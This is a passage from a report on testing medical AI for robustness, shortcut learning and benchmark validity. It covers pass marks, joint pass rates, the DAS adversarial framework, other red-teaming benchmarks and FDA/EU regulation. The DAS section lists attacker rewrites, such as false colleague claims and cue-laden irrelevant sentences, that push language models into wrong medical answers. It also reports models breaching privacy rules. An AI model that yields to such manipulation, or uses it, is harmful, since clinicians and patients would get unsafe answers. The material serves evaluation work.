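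Gu and colleagues had clinicians assess what medical benchmarks measure and found wide differences, although developers treat the benchmarks as interchangeable. A high score on one benchmark is therefore no reason to skip a test that the intended use requires.

Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, propose writing these choices down as a robustness specification. For each task, it names what could degrade the input and which measure of performance has to hold up. They contrast this with tests that search for any altered input x′ within a fixed distance of the original x:

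‖x′ − x‖ < ε

The limit ε makes the search easy to define, but it doesn't make the altered inputs look like anything a hospital would see.

One of their examples is a program that drafts reports from MRI scans. Its specification has ten items, including scanners from the four leading manufacturers, common imaging artefacts, conversations of up to 15 turns and images that aren't MRI scans. A tester could turn each item into a few measurements. But the example gives no pass marks, and a model that recognises signs of treatment rather than the disease could satisfy all ten items. A specification should also list the features a model might use as shortcuts, and the test groups in which those features and the disease occur separately.

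Even a basic specification would improve on current practice. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. Only 9.8% had results on data from external sites.

### Fixing the pass marks

Before running the model, the tester should record its exact version, the decision threshold, how refusals will be scored and the minimum passing result for each test group. A tester who sets the minimum afterwards will be tempted to set it just below what the model achieved.

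The pass mark should allow for chance. If the department requires a sensitivity of 85% in undrained patients and the test includes 100 of them, a model that gets 85 right could easily have a true sensitivity below 85%. It needs to get 92 right for the whole 95% Wilson interval to lie at or above 85%.

A model that falls below the 85% threshold is unsuitable for this department, even if it does so only because undrained cases are hard. Comparing it with a control model helps the developer decide whether a repair is worth trying.

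### Two hundred cases, four conditions

A hypothetical test for the emergency department has 200 real X-rays, 50 in each of the four test groups. The tester makes a second version of each X-ray with the drain added or erased, and a third that imitates the new scanner's images. Finally, the tester asks the question without an image.

| Condition | What the model should do | Cases that have passed so far | Share of 200 |
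|---|---|---|---|
| Original X-ray | Give the right diagnosis | 180 | 90% |
| Drain added or erased | Give the same diagnosis | 150 | 75% |
| New scanner's style | Give the same diagnosis | 135 | 67.5% |
| No image | Abstain | 108 | 54% |

The joint pass rate is the share of cases that pass every condition, which is 54% here. A model that always answers would fail the last condition, and a model that always abstains would fail the first three, so both would score zero.

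Separate tests on different patients can't show how often a model would pass every test on the same case. If a model passes each of two tests on 80% of cases, the joint pass rate could be anywhere from 60%, if no case fails both, to 80%, if the same cases fail both. The tester has to run the same cases under every condition to measure the joint rate.

The joint rate, the share of cases on which a model passes every condition, can only fall or stay the same as conditions are added. If a model passes each condition 95% of the time and its failures are unrelated, it will pass all four conditions on 81% of cases and all ten on 60%. A more thorough test can therefore make the same model look worse, so joint rates are comparable only between models tested on the same conditions.

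The joint rate of 54% also doesn't show which failures are dangerous, because it counts every failure equally. Suppose 25 of the 30 cases lost in the second row are pneumothoraces whose drain the tester erased. The test had only 50 such cases, so the model misses at least half of them, and the department can't use it. If the 30 cases were instead healthy lungs with an added drain, the model would be raising false alarms, which waste a doctor's time but are much less likely to kill anyone.

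The losses in the table also depend on the order of the rows. The 15 cases lost to the scanner include only those that had already passed the change of drain, so the scanner may cause more failures than that. The tester should run every case through every condition, including cases that have already failed, to be able to report a separate pass rate for each condition.

As with rewritten cases, some losses may be random, so the tester should also repeat the unchanged X-rays. If the model has a 5% chance of changing a right answer each time, about 162 of the 180 right answers would stay right through two repeats, compared with the 135 that stayed right with the new drain status and scanner style. There is also sampling error. With 200 cases, the 95% interval around 54% runs from 47% to 61%.

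### Reading the pattern

Separate results for each condition can point to a cause. None of the patterns below proves the cause, so the last column gives the check to run next.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Good accuracy at other hospitals, weak on undrained pneumothorax | A shortcut that works at all the hospitals, or harder cases | Match cases on size and compare with a control model |
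| Weak at another hospital, similar results across the test groups | Different patients, labels or image quality, or a shortcut nobody has suspected | Adjust for case mix, re-read the labels and search for new features |
| AUC holds at another hospital, but false alarms rise | The threshold doesn't suit the new machine or patients | Choose a threshold on separate local data |
| Fails on edited images, passes on similar real ones | Traces of the editing | Run a no-change edit and a control model |
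| Accuracy barely falls without the image | The question gives the answer away | Swap in images with the same and the opposite label |
| Follows swapped images, but one test group is weak | The model uses the image but relies on the wrong feature in it | Change only the suspect feature |
| Right diagnosis with invented findings | The explanation doesn't match the image | Have a radiologist check each finding |
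| Abstains without an image, and often with one | The model is too cautious | Compare models at the same false refusal rate |

### DAS, an automated combination

The fullest existing combination of such tests, DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic), is for language models that read text. Pan, Jian and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), and Nature Health published a revised version of the paper in July 2026 as *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*. DAS tests robustness, privacy, bias and hallucination. The team applied it to 15 models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models.

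For the main robustness test, the team took 100 MedQA questions that a model had answered correctly. A language model acting as the attacker then rewrote each question with one or more of six tools:

- replacing the right option with "None of the options are correct"
- asking for all the wrong answers instead of the right one
- adding plausible wrong options
- inserting an irrelevant sentence
- claiming that colleagues or a recent case favour a wrong answer
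- changing a measurement to an impossible value and adding an option that says so

The irrelevant sentences can contain subtle cues to an answer option. In a question about immune signals, where one option was IL-13, the attacker added that the patient's cousin had a favourite number, 13, and o3 answered incorrectly. The attacker had up to five rounds per question, started from the original wording each time and stopped at the first wrong answer.

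The median model failed on 94% of questions it had previously answered correctly. The best, o4-mini, failed on 69%. The team also gave the six strongest models altered cases from HealthBench, a collection of open-ended health questions with physicians' marking criteria. The attacker picked a criterion that the model had met and rewrote the case once to try to make the model fail it. This worked 76% of the time on average.

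For its hallucination test, DAS used 131 unaltered prompts from *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), a study in which 80 clinicians, students and engineers tried to provoke bad answers. Seven checkers judged the new models' answers, each looking for one kind of error, such as a false fact or an invented citation. In the other two tests, models broke privacy rules in 86% of scenarios without any attack, and a single misleading sentence changed their recommendations in 81% of the bias cases.

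### What the DAS figures mean

MCML's *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), a summary from the institute where several team members work, presents DAS as showing why medical AI "fails in the real world". But as with *MedFuzz*, DAS's failure rates measure only how often an attacker succeeds within five rounds. If each round had the same independent chance of success, o4-mini's 69% would correspond to about 21% per round, and the median model's 94% to about 43%. Those per-round rates are still bad but give a different impression.

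Asking the model for all the wrong answers caused failures in 60% of cases on average, more than any other tool. Pan and colleagues rate this tool as clinically implausible, but argue that a model that fails it has memorised medicine without understanding it. That conclusion is too strong, because they count an incomplete list as wrong. A model that classifies each of five options correctly 95% of the time would get the whole list right only 77% of the time.

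Some rewrites were also faulty. Two physicians examined samples of 100 and found 96% of the reversed questions valid, but only 86% of those with extra options. If 4% of rewrites are faulty, five rounds will include at least one faulty rewrite 18% of the time. A search that stops at the first answer marked wrong is especially likely to stop at a faulty one.

Another problem is that every attack also included an instruction saying that more than one option could be correct. This instruction alone cut the scores of Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 by over 35%. If the team chose the 100 questions under the original instruction, as its description suggests, the new instruction may have caused many of those models' failures without any effect from the six tools. Running the questions with only the new instruction would show how many.

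The results are repeatable. When the team ran the robustness tests three times on three models, standard deviations were between 0.5 and 5.3 percentage points. This rules out a lucky attack as the explanation, but the HealthBench test still has to be run on unchanged cases to show how often a model stops meeting a criterion without any attack.

The paper gives the average hallucination rate as 74%, yet it also reports 62.6% for the nine proprietary models and 72.5% for the six open ones, which average to 66.6%. The difference probably comes from a correction for the checkers' own mistakes:

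true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The checkers' sensitivity was 83.2%, and their reported accuracy implies a specificity of about 80.6%. The formula then turns 66.6% into 74%.

The correction depends on the accuracy of those two figures. Pan and colleagues calculated them from bad answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and good answers that physicians had written or approved for HealthBench. The bad and good answers came from different sources, the same flaw that led to shortcuts in the COVID-19 models, so the checkers may have been responding partly to style. All the prompts had also made older models hallucinate, so the 74% figure doesn't show how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use.

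The automated judge agreed better with clinicians elsewhere, matching the physicians' verdict on 189 of 197 HealthBench answers and 186 of 200 privacy answers. The paper's discussion also cites a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.952 as evidence for the privacy judge, but according to the methods section, that figure measures agreement between two physicians.

DAS also doesn't produce a joint pass rate, because each of its four parts uses different cases. A model's privacy and hallucination rates can't show how many patients would get an answer that is both safe and true.

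### Adaptive or fixed questions

An adaptive test is harder to memorise than a fixed one, and DAS costs only $8 to $12 per 100 MedQA questions, so it can be repeated after every update. But each model faces different questions, so two models' failure rates may differ by chance or because the attacker was better suited to one of the models. On HealthBench, the six models didn't differ significantly (p = 0.43).

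Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), of the company John Snow Labs, instead gave 11 models the same 690 scenarios in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*. The scenarios cover nine areas, including medical errors, privacy, bias and ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ranged from 0.791 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.984 for X-BAI.

GPT-4o scored 0.948 on this benchmark. In DAS, no model did better than o4-mini, which failed on 69% of the MedQA questions it had first answered correctly, so GPT-4o's failure rate was at least 69%. The results differ mainly because this benchmark averages partial marks over fixed scenarios, while DAS counts a question as failed if the model makes a single error in up to five attacks. Neither result estimates how often GPT-4o would fail in a clinic.

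Feier and colleagues argue that the lowest score matters more than the average, because one bad answer can harm a patient. The principle is sound, but the lowest of 690 scores is a poor measure because it depends on a single answer. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 with a minimum of 0, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.887 with a minimum of 0.53. Ranking by the minimum would make GPT-3.5 Turbo the safer choice. The share of scenarios scoring below a threshold set in advance would be a more stable measure.

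GPT-5 did the first round of marking, although it was also one of the models tested. Clinicians reviewed 760 answers, about 10% of the total, including all those from high-risk scenarios. They found that GPT-5's marks were too high when a sympathetic tone masked a missing safety step, for example in cases of chest pain or suicidal thoughts. Testers who use an automated judge should have clinicians check the high-risk cases first.

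### Private and renewed test sets

An independent group can help prevent overfitting to a benchmark by keeping the cases on a server it controls, letting developers submit a model rather than download the images, and returning only a few overall results. The group should also limit the number of submissions, because repeated scores still allow overfitting.

The group running the tests can also replace the cases regularly. For image models, it would collect cases from new patients, using the same rules for labels and test groups. The new cases may be harder than the old ones, so the group should run a few unchanged reference models on both sets. If the reference models score lower on the new set, that set is harder, and a fall in another model's score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has got worse.

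Software can renew text questions much faster. Zhang and colleagues generate new consultation questions for DyReMe partly because models may have seen public exams during training, and DAS generates new versions on every run. The methods behind both are harder to renew. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could overfit to their six tools. A model would then pass new questions of a familiar kind but fail on a new kind of trick.

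### Retesting a repaired model

After a failed test, a developer may try to remove the shortcut and run the test again. The second result will be too high if the first one guided the repair. Suppose a developer tests 20 repaired versions on the same 100 patients, each version has a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are independent. The best of the 20 will score about 87% by luck. An unbiased estimate of its accuracy requires patients who played no part in the choice.

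The rare patients needed for testing are also useful for repairing a model. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes a method that first trains a "teacher" network on a small set of carefully balanced images. A second network then learns from a large biased dataset while imitating the teacher. In many cases, the second network matched a model trained on unbiased data, even on out-of-distribution images. But a hospital with 50 undrained pneumothoraces can't train the teacher and test the second network on the same cases, so it has to divide them before training begins.

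Pan and colleagues suggest feeding the failures that DAS finds back into training. This is a reasonable way to improve a model, as long as the next test uses different questions and some attacks the model hasn't trained on.

The new test should also vary how strongly the suspect feature predicts the disease. Müller and Berens (2026) compared repair methods in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. One task was to detect pleural effusion when the patient's sex predicted it in the training data. The best methods trained the network more often on rare combinations of sex and disease and also separated its internal features for sex from those for disease. The repaired networks differed internally in ways their classification scores did not show, so two of them could score the same on one test set and behave differently when the correlation changes.

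Finally, the developer should repeat the tests that the model passed the first time. A model that can no longer rely on drains may instead rely on signs of a portable scanner, and a retest limited to drains would miss this.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act classes most diagnostic AI as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life. It doesn't define a test group or set a pass mark, and Xian and colleagues find the Act too vague to guide testing in a particular medical field.

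These duties don't apply yet, although Boland and colleagues and others writing in 2025 expected the Act to take effect in 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

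The main US document on testing is still a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in January 2025. Its recommendations are not binding. According to Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, the draft recommends that manufacturers report results separately by sex, age, race, disease variables, clinical site, imaging equipment and other relevant confounding factors. It also recommends that they check, where feasible, whether repeated measurements agree. McDermott's *FDA Reveals AI Development Cheat Sheet via Draft Guidances* adds that manufacturers should explain how the test data are independent of the development data.

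A chest drain would count as a confounding factor only if someone thinks to name it. A manufacturer could also report results for every site and scanner without breaking them down by suspect feature and diagnosis together, the comparison that exposes a shortcut. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the draft is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

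The FDA's final guidance on changing a model after authorisation, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer describe in advance the changes it plans and how it will test them. Before anyone knows whether a repair has worked, the manufacturer could use the plan to commit to testing the repaired model on new patients against fixed pass marks.

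The FDA is still gathering views on generative AI, which includes models that write reports. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper on assessing such devices before and after they reach the market (FDA, 2026). The paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) describes the paper's main proposal, a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how doctors train, in which benchmark tests are followed by confirmation in clinical use. Comments closed on October 19, and Taylor lists draft guidance on generative AI among the agency's priorities for the same fiscal year.
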